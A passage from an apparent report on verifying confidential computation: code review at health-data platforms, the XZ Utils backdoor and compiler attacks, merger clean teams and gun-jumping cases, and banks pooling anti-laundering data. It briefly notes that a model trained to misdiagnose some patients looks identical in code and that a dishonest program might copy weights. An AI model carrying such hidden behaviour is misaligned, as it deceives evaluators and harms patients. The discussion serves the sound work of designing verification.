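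England's cancer registry uses a more old-fashioned method. Researchers develop their code on the Simulacrum, a synthetic dataset that imitates the registry's records, and send it to the registry's analysts. The analysts run it on the real records and return only summary results. An analyst can question a strange request before running it. However, every run takes staff time, and an analyst can run a program without fully understanding it.

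### What a reader can learn from code

A competent reader can see which records a program requests, what it calculates and which files it is written to produce. She can also look for instructions that send data over a network, although disconnecting the machine is safer. OpenSAFELY's designers made ehrQL readable for people without deep technical knowledge, which should help a doctor or a privacy campaigner check that a dementia study selects patients with dementia.

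Some leaks depend on the data. A program that counts patients by town and diagnosis is harmless unless some town has only one patient with a particular disease, so someone has to check the results as well as the code.

Other problems may lie in code that the reader never opens. A researcher's 50-line script may rely on packages with hundreds of thousands of lines. OpenSAFELY reduces this risk by supplying fixed sets of software. Reviewers can examine each set once and need not worry about packages the researcher chose, though they still have to trust whoever wrote the packages in the set.

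Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. Reviewers can reject any code they don't understand, but a clever saboteur will write code they wrongly believe they understand.

There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers catch such sabotage. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few deliberately flawed changes to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system. The researchers concluded that an attacker could succeed this way, but a Linux Foundation advisory board later found that the developers had rejected or ignored every flawed change. These attempts were too few to estimate a success rate.

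Evidence on ordinary security flaws is less encouraging. In a 2013 experiment led by Anne Edmundson, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. A carefully disguised flaw would presumably be harder to find. These studies tested human reviewers, and AI models may well do better, but a saboteur can use the same models to check whether a disguise works.

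### Making sure that the approved code is the code that runs

Code review protects a system only if the machine runs the code that was reviewed. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should, and he traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the project's trust had hidden the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the package that people downloaded but not in the public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed the whole attack.

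Reproducible builds address this kind of mismatch. A build turns source code into the program that a computer runs. When two people build the same source, their programs often differ in trivial ways, such as the recorded build time or the order of files. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone who follows the same instructions gets an identical program with an identical fingerprint. A reviewer can then read the source, build it and check that the fingerprint matches that of the program on the server. This does not protect against a compromised compiler, the tool that performs the build. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

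A digital signature records who approved a particular fingerprint. A hospital could set its server to run only programs that two named reviewers have signed. Any later change to a program would make its signatures invalid.

OpenSAFELY has part of this chain. Its log gives the fingerprint of the researcher's code, and a project file names the software that ran it. This makes old analyses much easier to repeat. Nab and colleagues cite a study of research code on a public archive in which 74% of R files failed to run, and 56% still failed after some automatic repairs. But the project file in the pharmacy study identifies its query software only as "ehrql:v1". Someone can later attach that label to a newer version, which isn't possible with a full fingerprint. The server also copies whatever is on the selected branch, the current line of work in a project, so the log shows which version ran but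 not that anyone approved it.

### When the owner cannot publish

The BMA, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy group medConfidential all support OpenSAFELY, although they had objected to earlier plans for national analysis of GP records. Publishing the code probably helped persuade them, since anyone who doubts a study can check what it did. The platform also leaves the records where they were and prevents researchers from browsing them, so it's hard to say how much of the support is due to publishing the code.

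A company with a secret algorithm can't earn trust this way. If it tested its sepsis model on OpenSAFELY, it would have to publish the code within a year, and the platform wouldn't run the model if it were a neural network. Publishing everything except the weights would reveal little more than how to multiply and add numbers. A model trained to misdiagnose certain patients would have exactly the same code as one trained to diagnose everyone correctly.

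The hospital could still insist on publishing the trusted software that calculates and rounds the score, because that software need not contain any of the company's secrets. Evaluators of AI models have a further difficulty, because their own code may contain the secret test questions.

The company could also publish its hidden model's fingerprint every time the model runs, which would give the public a record like EscrowAI's ledger. But outsiders would still have to take someone's word for what the model does. If a few reviewers read the code in confidence, outsiders would have to take the reviewers' word, and both the company and the hospital would have to trust them.

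## Clean teams in mergers between competitors

When one competitor wants to buy another, each appoints a clean team, a restricted group of employees and outside advisers who may see the other company's sensitive information but may not pass on the details. The team reads the actual contracts and costs, without an enclave or added noise, and tells its own directors in general terms what they mean.

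Suppose a company that makes cardboard boxes wants to buy a rival. Its directors can't choose a sensible price for the rival without knowing what the rival's customers pay, when their contracts end and how much each box costs to make. If the merger is meant to save money by closing a factory, they also need a comparison of the two companies' costs at each factory.

But the deal may fail, and the buyer would then know how far its rival could cut the price for each customer. The two companies could also use what they learned to keep prices high, since neither would have to guess what the other was charging. In guidance from March 2018, FTC staff warned that illegal information sharing can harm competition much as an anticompetitive merger does. They gave the example of a hair transplant company whose chief executive repeatedly swapped price floors and expansion plans with the head of a firm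 it planned to merge with. The FTC did not challenge the merger, but it brought charges over the exchange.

A hospital and a software vendor each guard their own secret, but merging competitors may both want to share theirs. The law restricts the exchange anyway because it could raise prices for customers, who have no say in it.

### What the law forbids before a deal closes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. It applies to merging companies until the deal closes. For large deals, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 also requires the companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, and it bars the buyer from taking control during a waiting period, usually 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the wait can last many months.

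Breaking these rules is called gun-jumping, which Winston & Strawn's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6 Million Civil Penalty to Settle Gun-Jumping Charges* (2025) defines as unlawful coordination between buyer and seller before closing, such as the buyer starting to run the seller's business. FTC staff say that exchanging sensitive information can be part of gun-jumping, but that most cases also involve actual coordination.

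The staff recommend clean teams as one of several precautions. They also advise sellers to release less information at the start, when there are many bidders, and to share the details only with the few who remain at the end.

### A clean team agreement, clause by clause

In March 2024 the US packaging company International Paper signed a clean team agreement with its British rival DS Smith, which it later bought. The agreement is on International Paper's website (*Clean Team Agreement*, 2024). Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) is between the British product-testing company and EQT, an investment firm that was considering a bid for Intertek. EQT invests in many companies, some of which may compete with Intertek.

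Each side lists its team members, and the other side must consent to any additions. International Paper and DS Smith could also end any member's access at any time for any reason. If Intertek or EQT proposes a new member and the other does not reply within 12 hours, silence counts as consent, so a missed email could let someone in by accident. A request sent after 8 p.m. counts as sent at 8 the next morning.

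Both agreements exclude people who could use the information at work. International Paper and DS Smith each promised that no clean team member took part in day-to-day or strategic decisions on pricing, sales or marketing for products on which the two companies competed, or might compete within two years. They allowed exceptions only if the work strictly required it, nobody else could assess the information, and the other side's lawyers agreed in writing.

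International Paper named six employees to the clean team: three from law or compliance, two from finance, and its vice president for strategy. The last choice looks odd because the FTC's staff advise against including anyone responsible for strategy, but a strategy executive may work on acquisitions and never deal with customers. The job title alone doesn't show whether that was the case here, and DS Smith had little to rely on besides International Paper's promise. The outside members came from two law firms, a bank, an accounting firm and two economics consultancies.

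Some documents are too sensitive even for the employees on a clean team. Advanced Medical Solutions' *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) lets the company for sale mark material for regulators as "Outside Counsel Only", which keeps it within a team of external advisers. One reason for this restriction is that another competitor may make a rival bid and receive the same information. International Paper (2024) dealt with this in a separate agreement on legal material, which would give a rival bidder the most sensitive documents only on the same restricted terms.

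Clean team members can report to colleagues outside the team, but they have to remove the detail first. International Paper's team could report prices and costs only in a form that did not identify any customer, supplier or product. It could tell the directors that DS Smith's margins were a little higher than expected, but not what a particular supermarket paid for its boxes.

The FTC's staff also suggest hiding customers' names before the clean team sees the documents. This works poorly in a small market, where people can guess which customer buys a third of all the boxes. The staff also warn that bidders may be able to combine several documents to recover a detail removed from each, which is the same weakness that lets the newspaper learn what Jane Smith bought.

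Old information is usually less dangerous, because prices change. International Paper's definition of sensitive information covers "recent, present or future" customers but sets no cut-off date. The US antitrust agencies once had a more exact test for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which other industries also followed. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none contributing more than 25% of it. The 25% limit is a dominance rule like those that statistical offices use. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so companies must now rely on their lawyers' judgement.

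### Lawyers as output checkers

Before a report leaves the clean team, an outside competition lawyer reads it and removes anything too specific. In both merger agreements, this lawyer works for the side that receives the information, whereas at a statistical office the party that holds the data does the review. International Paper's lawyers cleared the reports its directors read, and the agreement gave DS Smith no right to see them.

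This arrangement makes sense because the report contains the buyer's thinking, including its estimate of the other company's worth. A seller who read it could hold out for the highest price the buyer would pay. Both sides therefore have information to protect in the same document, as AI developers and their evaluators do.

But the seller has to rely on lawyers whom the buyer pays. The lawyers have some reason to be strict, since a leak could expose their client to a fine and damage their own reputation. They may be less careful about a detail that is useful to the buyer and hard to trace. A neutral lawyer could check the report for both sides without showing it to the seller, but both would then have to trust that lawyer with everything.

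### When the deal collapses

If the talks between Intertek and EQT fail, each company must wait twelve months before giving a clean team member a commercial job in the areas where the two compete. For someone who leaves the team early, this cooling-off period starts on the day that person last had access to the information. International Paper and DS Smith instead agreed to keep members out of such jobs for as long as competition law required. That is more flexible, but it gives managers no fixed date after which they can move someone back to sales.

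The companies must also destroy or return the documents. Intertek and EQT have 10 working days to do this after a deal fails, a team member leaves or the other side makes a reasonable request. They may keep copies that the law requires and those in automatic backups, so some of the information will remain. The FTC's staff recommend that bidders also destroy any analysis they made from the documents, because a spreadsheet that estimates a rival's costs can be as useful as the original figures.

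International Paper and DS Smith each had to keep a record of what they disclosed, when and how. If one company later suspected the other of misusing a price, it could check its own record to see whether it had ever disclosed that price, but the record would not show what the people who received it did with it.

### UnitedHealth and the sealed envelope

In July 2005 the US health insurer UnitedHealth agreed to buy a smaller competitor, PacifiCare. Both were preparing to sell drug insurance under a new government programme for older people, and both were negotiating with Omnicare, the country's largest pharmacy for nursing homes. UnitedHealth agreed to pay Omnicare 12% below a standard wholesale price. PacifiCare broke off its talks and later got a much better deal. After the merger closed that December, UnitedHealth dropped its own contract and joined PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, arguing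 that the two insurers had conspired to push down its prices.

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2009), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described the safeguards in detail. PacifiCare's outside lawyers reviewed its documents before UnitedHealth could see them. One confidentiality agreement limited ordinary secrets to the UnitedHealth staff investigating the deal, and a second limited the most sensitive ones to a smaller clean team. UnitedHealth did not see PacifiCare's contracts with nursing-home pharmacies, because its antitrust lawyer had forbidden it.

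UnitedHealth did receive averages and ranges. PacifiCare disclosed that it expected an average discount of 16% on brand-name drugs, according to the Seventh Circuit in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2011). Omnicare later accepted the same discount.

An actuary working for UnitedHealth also met PacifiCare's staff to compare the two companies' average bids for the government programme. The PacifiCare staff at the meeting were still working on their company's bid, so the actuary gave them UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope meant for someone who was not working on it. The actuary had learned PacifiCare's average, and so then withdrew from UnitedHealth's negotiations with the government.

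Information still leaked from the system. A member of UnitedHealth's team testified that the team had consulted colleagues outside it about what it had learned, because it needed their help to judge what mattered. The actuary wrote a summary for UnitedHealth's executives and intended the lawyers to remove anything sensitive, but the trial record did not show whether they read it. The record also did not show who at PacifiCare opened the envelope.

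Omnicare still lost, in the trial court and on appeal. The judges found that the insurers had shared only general information and had good reasons to share it. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges* describes the appeal ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on the subject. According to Manatt's *Cautious Due Diligence Defeats Allegations of Conspiracy and Gun Jumping*, the appeal judges wrote of high-level pricing data "policed by outside counsel". That description seems generous, given the doubt about the actuary's summary.

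The ruling is also weaker evidence for clean teams than it may seem. The insurers' precautions were good enough to win the lawsuit, but nobody established that they kept confidential information from leaking. To reach a jury, Omnicare needed evidence that tended to rule out the possibility that the insurers had acted independently. The trial judge accepted that pricing staff might have received information they should not have had, but held that this did not by itself suggest a conspiracy.

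### Three deals that ended in penalties

In January 2014, the particleboard maker Flakeboard agreed to buy three mills from its competitor SierraPine for about $107 million. Flakeboard wanted one of them, in Springfield, Oregon, closed. The contract let SierraPine keep that mill open until the waiting period ended, but the companies closed it before then, when a labour dispute threatened to make the plan public. SierraPine gave Flakeboard a list of the mill's customers, with contact details and the amounts they bought, and Flakeboard passed it to its sales staff. The government's complaint (Federal Register, 2014) quotes a Flakeboard sales manager who wrote that the mill's business would become "fair game" after the announcement.

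The mill closed in March. In September the companies abandoned the deal because the US Department of Justice had concerns about another product they both made. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2014) describes the settlement, in which the companies paid $3.8 million in penalties and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million, roughly its profit from the customers it had gained. But the mill stayed closed, its workers had gone and Flakeboard's sales staff still knew who the customers were.

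A clean team would have kept the list away from the sales staff only if the companies had obeyed its rules. A confidentiality agreement is of little use when the party it protects is willing to waive it. SierraPine helped Flakeboard win SierraPine's customers, so neither company had a reason to report the other.

In December 2014, the European telecoms group Altice signed a contract to buy the Portuguese operator PT Portugal. The European Commission found that PT Portugal had asked for and followed Altice's instructions on commercial decisions before the deal was approved. According to a court press release republished by IEU Monitoring, the companies exchanged sensitive information from the day they signed. The Commission found that Altice had received some of it outside any confidentiality agreement.

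In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify the deal in time and another €62.25 million for carrying it out too early. Engel, Kuhn and Liu (2023) report in *Gun-Jumping in M&A* that the EU's highest court upheld both fines but cut one by €3.1 million. Together with an earlier reduction, this brought the total to about €115 million. According to Eubelius' *Practices that M&A dealmakers should avoid*, the court agreed with Altice on one small point, that it had been entitled to oppose PT Portugal's launch of a television channel for dogs because doing so protected the company's reputation and so its value.

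The judges treated the exchange of information as evidence that Altice had taken control. Hengeler Mueller (2024) notes that the judges left open whether an exchange could count as gun-jumping by itself. Such an exchange can still break the ordinary ban on anticompetitive agreements. In July 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), that monthly exchanges between 14 Portuguese banks could by themselves restrict competition, and left the final decision to a Portuguese court.

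In the most recent of these cases, Verdun Oil and XCL Resources, which had the same management, agreed in July 2021 to buy the oil company EP Energy for $1.4 billion. Legal Dive reports that the companies coordinated for 94 days. According to Akerman's *FTC Imposes Record "Gun Jumping" Penalty For Illegal Pre-Merger Conduct* (2025), they halted production, made management decisions together and exchanged sensitive information during the waiting period.

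In January 2025 they agreed to pay $5.6 million, a US record for gun-jumping. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025) reports that EP, the seller, paid half. The total was 0.4% of the deal price, which may not deter a buyer who expects to gain more by starting early.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal*, the settlement also requires the companies, for ten years, to employ an antitrust compliance officer, train their staff every year and use a clean team agreement in future deals. The FTC's staff had recommended clean teams to everyone in 2018, and the settlement made them a legal duty for these three companies.

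### Knowledge that nobody can delete

An enclave can destroy its key when a test ends, but a clean team member will still remember some of what she saw. The rules can only affect what she does next. They exclude people who would find the information useful, temporarily bar team members from jobs where they might be tempted to use it, and subject the company to penalties if anyone breaks them.

Some data owners don't restrict how people use what they remember. The *Confidentiality Agreement* (2026) of Malta's Continental Shelf Department lets people who have read the department's information use their unwritten "mental impressions" for any purpose. This is realistic, since nobody can prove that a memory influenced a decision. But it would defeat the purpose of a clean team, because a sales manager who remembered a single number could use it to undercut a rival.

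A cooling-off period works best for knowledge that soon loses its value. After twelve months, many of a packaging company's prices will have changed, so a former team member who returns to sales will know little of use. A manufacturing method may still be valuable after ten years, and no company would bar an employee from a job for that long.

In return, the companies get readers who can notice things nobody told them to look for. Suppose a clean team member finds that the rival's largest customer may cancel its contract if the company changes hands. That could greatly change the value of the deal, but a program written to compare average prices would miss it. She can also ask for another document or explain to the directors why a healthy-looking average is misleading. An AI model could also do much of this reading, inside an enclave that deletes its notes afterwards, but someone would still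 have to check its report.

The people best able to judge the material are often those the rules exclude. A finance director may not know whether a 16% discount on drugs is unusual, but someone who negotiates such discounts would. UnitedHealth's team sought help from outside the team for this reason, and the exception in International Paper's agreement addresses the same problem. A recently retired negotiator might be a better choice, as might a specialist consultant who does not also advise competitors.

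In a test of an AI model, human readers could not memorise billions of weights, which a dishonest program might copy, but an engineer could remember a better training method after reading a single paragraph. An evaluator's most revealing questions would also be easy to remember. A clean team could therefore examine a model's behaviour and safeguards with little risk to the weights, but a one-year cooling-off period would do little to protect the ideas its members remembered.

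## Banks pooling evidence of financial crime

Suppose a swindler persuades a pensioner to send £9,000 to a student's account at one bank. An hour later the student sends £8,900 to a new café company's account at a second bank. That afternoon the company sends £8,800 to an account at a third, whose owner moves it abroad. Each bank sees money arrive and quickly leave, which is slightly suspicious but also happens when a student pays the deposit on a flat. Anyone who could see all three accounts would notice the same money moving from one to the next, less £100 each time.

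Criminals build such chains to launder money, which means hiding where it came from. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, gives a very rough estimate of $2 trillion to $5 trillion laundered a year. The authorities seize about 1% of the laundered money.

Banks already run software that looks for suspicious payments. Swift, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, estimates that about 70 to 95% of the software's alerts are false. Only 2 to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities, and investigators find fewer than a tenth of those reports immediately useful. At those rates, 1,000 alerts produce fewer than ten immediately useful reports. Banks hope joint detection will reveal the chains and clear more innocent customers.

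### What stops banks from comparing notes

The second bank often can't ask the first about the student. Data-protection law restricts what banks may do with customers' records. Banks also owe their customers secrecy, and breaching it is a crime in some countries. Competition law is also a concern, because payment records show who a rival's best customers are. Many countries also forbid tipping off, which means letting suspects find out that a bank has reported them. This protects investigations, but it makes banks reluctant to mention a report even to another bank. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the result as information scattered across organisations that cannot link it.

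Banks can share such information only through a legal gateway, a provision that permits a disclosure the law would otherwise forbid. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act of 2001 lets financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and shields them from lawsuits for doing so. A bank must register with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, and check that the other bank has registered too. It may share the facts that made it suspicious, but not the report it filed or the fact that it filed one.

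The second bank could use this gateway to ask how long the student had held the account and where the £8,900 came from. But it would have to suspect something first, and the answer would trace the money back only one step. A launderer who moves the money in an afternoon may also have finished before the reply arrives.

### Singapore's shared platform

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, runs COSMIC, a platform where banks share evidence of financial crime. The Star's *‘Cosmic’ platform for financial institutions to share details* (2023) reports that MAS proposed it to catch criminals who move money across an "ever-shifting web of accounts". MAS developed it with six large banks, and a 2023 law sets out when and how the banks may share information, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*.

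COSMIC opened in April 2024. It covers misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026). A bank may share information only about a customer who shows enough warning signs. It may ask another bank about the customer if there are a few signs, volunteer information if the signs are stronger, and add the customer to a shared watchlist if they are strongest.

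The banks share information about real customers and read it in plain form. The legal thresholds and limits on who may use the platform protect this information, rather than any method of computing on hidden data. MAS can also see what the banks share.

FATF, which sets international standards against money laundering, reports the platform's first-year results in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). The banks filed 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions, worth S$1.6 billion in total. They also closed 1,152 accounts and began watching another 91 customers more closely. *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* (Sun, 2026) adds that the platform helped detect two suspicious networks.

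These are the best real-world figures for any of the bank projects described here, but they don't show how much crime COSMIC prevented. The S$1.6 billion is the value of suspicious transactions, not of money recovered, and nobody has reported how many of the closed accounts belonged to innocent people. MAS nevertheless plans to add more banks and more types of crime. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) dates the plan to August 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS will weigh the expansion against the risk that banks drop legitimate customers just to avoid trouble.

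### Matching lists without showing them

A bank that asks about a customer on COSMIC reveals the customer's name. Private set intersection would let two banks find the accounts that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. In one common version, the banks turn each account number into a large number $h$ by a public rule. The first bank has a secret number $a$ and the second has a secret number $b$. The first sends $h^a$ for each account on its list, and the second raises this to the power $b$. They then do the same in the opposite order for the second bank's list. Because

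$$(h^a)^b=(h^b)^a,$$

an account on both lists ends up with the same value. The banks use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the secret numbers. Neither bank can therefore test every possible account number in private, as it could with the hashed email addresses that advertisers exchange.

The matches themselves can still reveal whom a bank suspects. If both lists contain suspects, a match shows the first bank that the second suspects the same customer, a disclosure that a tipping-off rule may forbid. A dishonest bank could also fill its list with thousands of ordinary account numbers to find out whom the other bank suspects. A cap on list length would limit this but would not stop a bank from asking about one particular person.

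Swift (2025) reports trials with 13 banks. In one part, the banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. Swift does not name the technique, though private set intersection suits this kind of task. Such a check would catch the student only if another bank had already become suspicious.

### Training one model at many banks

Banks can use federated learning to train one model on all their payments and find people not yet under suspicion. A central server sends every bank the same starting model. Each bank trains it on its own records and sends back the changes in the weights. The server averages the changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process.

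The changes can still reveal a customer's data. Suppose a simple model has one weight for each detail of a payment, plus a constant. Let $x$ be the list of details, $p$ the model's estimated probability of fraud, and $y$ 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 otherwise. If a bank trains the model on a single payment, the weights change in proportion to $(p-y)x$ and the constant changes in proportion to $(p-y)$. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second and recover every detail of the payment. Training on thousands of payments at once mixes their details and makes this much harder, but BIS warns that an attacker may still be able to reconstruct original data.

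One defence is secure aggregation, in which the banks add random numbers to their changes that cancel out when the server adds the changes up. The server then sees only the total, as in the ICO's example of three organisations averaging their spending. This is useless with only two banks, since either could subtract its own contribution from the total to find the other's. Secure aggregation also helps saboteurs, because if a corrupt employee sent changes that teach the model to ignore a certain pattern of transfers, the server could not tell which bank they came from.

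The British and American governments ran a prize competition for methods of this kind in 2022 and 2023. In its financial-crime track, teams searched synthetic payments from Swift for anomalies, using account details that simulated banks kept private. Each team built one model with all the data in one place and another with privacy protection. Comparing the two showed how much accuracy the team lost by protecting privacy, but not how much a bank gained by joining others. Hired attackers then tried to extract data from the finalists' systems.

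In Swift's own trials, the banks used federated learning on ten million artificial transactions, and the resulting model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as a model trained at a single institution. The design also used enclaves, according to Google Cloud, and secure aggregation, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*.

Swift did not say how many false alarms either model raised. That matters because a model can catch more fraud simply by flagging more payments. Swift planned to recruit more banks and then run a second phase with real transactions.

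### How much pooling adds

Project Aurora is more informative because BIS compared several arrangements on the same data. According to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the project's researchers invented payments among more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries and planted laundering schemes among them. In some schemes, the money passed through layers of accounts and shrank slightly at each one, like the pensioner's £9,000.

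The researchers first tried to put all the payment data in one place under homomorphic encryption. The encrypted data were too large for this to work, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. So they used homomorphic encryption only for account numbers and other identifying details, and had each bank add random noise to the rest before sharing it.

As the baseline, BIS used each bank's fixed rules, such as flagging deposits just below a reporting limit. The last column of this table converts the percentages into numbers of false alarms, assuming those rules raise 1,000.

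| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, fixed rules | Up to 25% | 1,000 |
| One bank, machine learning | Over 50% | About 600 |
| Federated learning only | Just under 70% | About 600 |
| Protected data pooled in each country | About 60% | 200 to 250 |
| Pooled in each country, federated across borders | About 70% | Under 250 |
| Protected data pooled across borders | About 75% | About 200 |

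BIS advertises that pooling data can find up to three times as many launderers, but it got that figure by comparing the best arrangement with one bank using fixed rules. A bank could get much of that gain by switching to machine learning without sharing any data. Pooling across borders finds at most 50% more launderers than machine learning without sharing. Its larger benefit is cutting false alarms by about two-thirds.

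Federated learning alone does not produce such a cut. The second bank can learn from it what a launderer's account tends to look like, but it still sees only its own payments and cannot trace the money back past the student. Even the detection rate is uncertain. According to BIS's summary, federated learning finds about twice as many launderers as the fixed rules. That would put its detection rate closer to 50% than 70%, no better than machine learning at a single bank.

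All of these figures may overstate the benefit of pooling, because the people who planted the schemes also chose how many banks each one spanned. The data had no missing fields, every bank recorded payments in the same way, and no scheme lasted more than 14 days. The researchers also knew who every launderer was, whereas a real bank can train a model only on launderers who have been caught. BIS accepted that it needed real-world tests, and in July 2025 it was inviting case studies for the next phase on its *Project Aurora* page.

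### The supervisor as host

In 2022 the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, gave twelve teams three months to build a system for pooling confidential data. *ACPR Tech Sprint on Confidential Data Pooling* (Dupont, 2022) reports that the teams used enclaves, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, federated learning and differential privacy, often in combination. All the methods worked on the task, but the data were fictitious and the problem was deliberately simplified.

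The ACPR did not rank the systems, because the best choice depended on each bank's data and needs. Some banks moved away from enclaves because of cost and their own computing policies, and one insisted on owning the finished detection model. The biggest limit on a system was how it combined data. A system that answers one question at a time, for example, can't support a model that searches a whole network for chains. Dupont also calls the systems' complexity, real or perceived, a major hurdle to adoption.

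The exercise prepared for an experiment on real data that was meant to test whether pooling improves detection, so the French supervisor still regarded this as an open question. The exercise itself did not measure any gain from pooling.

A supervisor is a natural host for such work because banks already give it confidential information, and it can punish a bank that misuses a rival's information. No institution could do the same for two rival states. But a bank that reveals a weakness in a joint project may worry about its next inspection, so the ACPR kept the exercise separate from its supervisory work. MAS takes a more active part. Mondo Visione reports that MAS has provided a secure environment for data from five banks, to test whether models trained on that data can detect scams before customers lose money.

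### What happened in the Netherlands

Dutch banks went further than most in pooling records of real payments. In July 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). The banks sent TMNL payment records with codes in place of names, starting with those of business customers. TMNL searched the records for patterns that crossed banks and sent alerts back. Couvée reported in *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* that the law had to change before the banks could add private individuals or let TMNL take over the banks' own screening.

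In October 2022, the Dutch government sent parliament a bill that, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, would have let banks outsource their monitoring to a joint body. The EU was negotiating its own rules at the time, and the Dutch government later compared the two in *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*. The bill covered all customers' payments except those below €100 by private individuals, but the EU regulation allows information sharing only about customers who present a higher risk, or about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they do.

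The EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more permissive in other ways. In any EU country, any firm with duties to prevent money laundering can join a partnership, and so can public bodies. Members may share customer details and, if the national financial intelligence unit agrees, suspicious transactions. They must notify their supervisors before they start, so that the supervisors can check the safeguards. A bank may not act solely on the shared information, and a human must be involved wherever the partnership uses AI.

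Limiting pooling to riskier customers makes chains much harder to find. The student's account looks ordinary until someone connects it with the café's, but the banks are not allowed to pool the student's payments until the account looks risky.

The Dutch government had wanted each country to be able to set its own rule, but no other government insisted on this, according to the finance minister's answers in *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2024), a record from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The European Parliament wanted one rule for everyone, and the European Commission feared that financial firms would move to whichever country read its powers most broadly. The minister said that TMNL could continue if it met the new requirements. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of compliance, said in Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak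 Nederlandse banken* that the regulation did not rule out every kind of cooperation.

In July 2024, however, the banks decided to wind TMNL down. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that they considered its model incompatible with the regulation. There seems to be no published count of launderers whom TMNL found and the banks would have missed on their own. *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), by the consultancy Projective Group, argues that the EU rules offer more room for collaboration than before. That may be true for banks that want to share information about suspects, but not for a system that searches everybody's payments.

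### Monitoring everyone to catch a few

The Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had opposed the bill from the start. In October 2022 it called the plan "a banking dragnet", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause ‘unprecedented mass surveillance’* (2022). In January 2023 it told parliament that very few payments involve laundering, so the banks would in effect be searching every customer to find a few criminals. Anyone wrongly labelled a high risk might be unable to get an account at any bank, with an expensive lawsuit as the only remedy. The authority also warned of discrimination and of later governments using the system for other purposes.

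One reply is that banks already have to monitor these payments separately, and do it badly. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million customers are launderers, and a system catches 750 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent customers. That is about 10,000 innocent people, or 13 for every launderer caught. If pooling cut false alarms by two-thirds, as in Aurora, about 6,700 fewer innocent people would be flagged. But the 3,300 or so still wrongly flagged would each suffer more harm if every bank acted on the mistake.

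Supporters could also cite the bill's safeguards. It required banks to replace names with codes, keep logs and make their own decision about each customer, and it banned algorithms whose results nobody could trace. IAPP's *Amendment to Dutch money laundering bill features further restrictions on data sharing* reports that, after earlier criticism, the drafters had narrowed the types of data banks could share. The authority welcomed the improvements but said its main objections still stood.

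Stronger encryption would not have met these objections either. It can stop an employee of the joint body from browsing people's payments, but the system would still check everyone, and somebody would have to identify the people it flagged. Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since commented on the Dutch law implementing the EU rules, saying such powers are justified only if they demonstrably work and protect privacy well enough. Statewatch's *More profiling and surveillance under new EU anti-money laundering rules* reports a call for regular independent audits of how banks and public bodies respect these rights.

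### Technology or permission

TMNL is the clearest evidence that legal permission mattered more than technology. The banks closed it after the EU agreed its rules, even though the software still worked as before. They might have tried harder to adapt it if it had been catching many launderers, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether it was. COSMIC uses no advanced cryptography and is growing because Singapore passed a law for it and the regulator wanted it.

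Aurora and the Swift trials could avoid the legal question because they used fictitious customers. Technical limits did force Aurora to give up full encryption. But BIS warns that encrypted records may still count as personal data if someone holds the key, so a bank could not assume that encryption exempted it from data-protection law.

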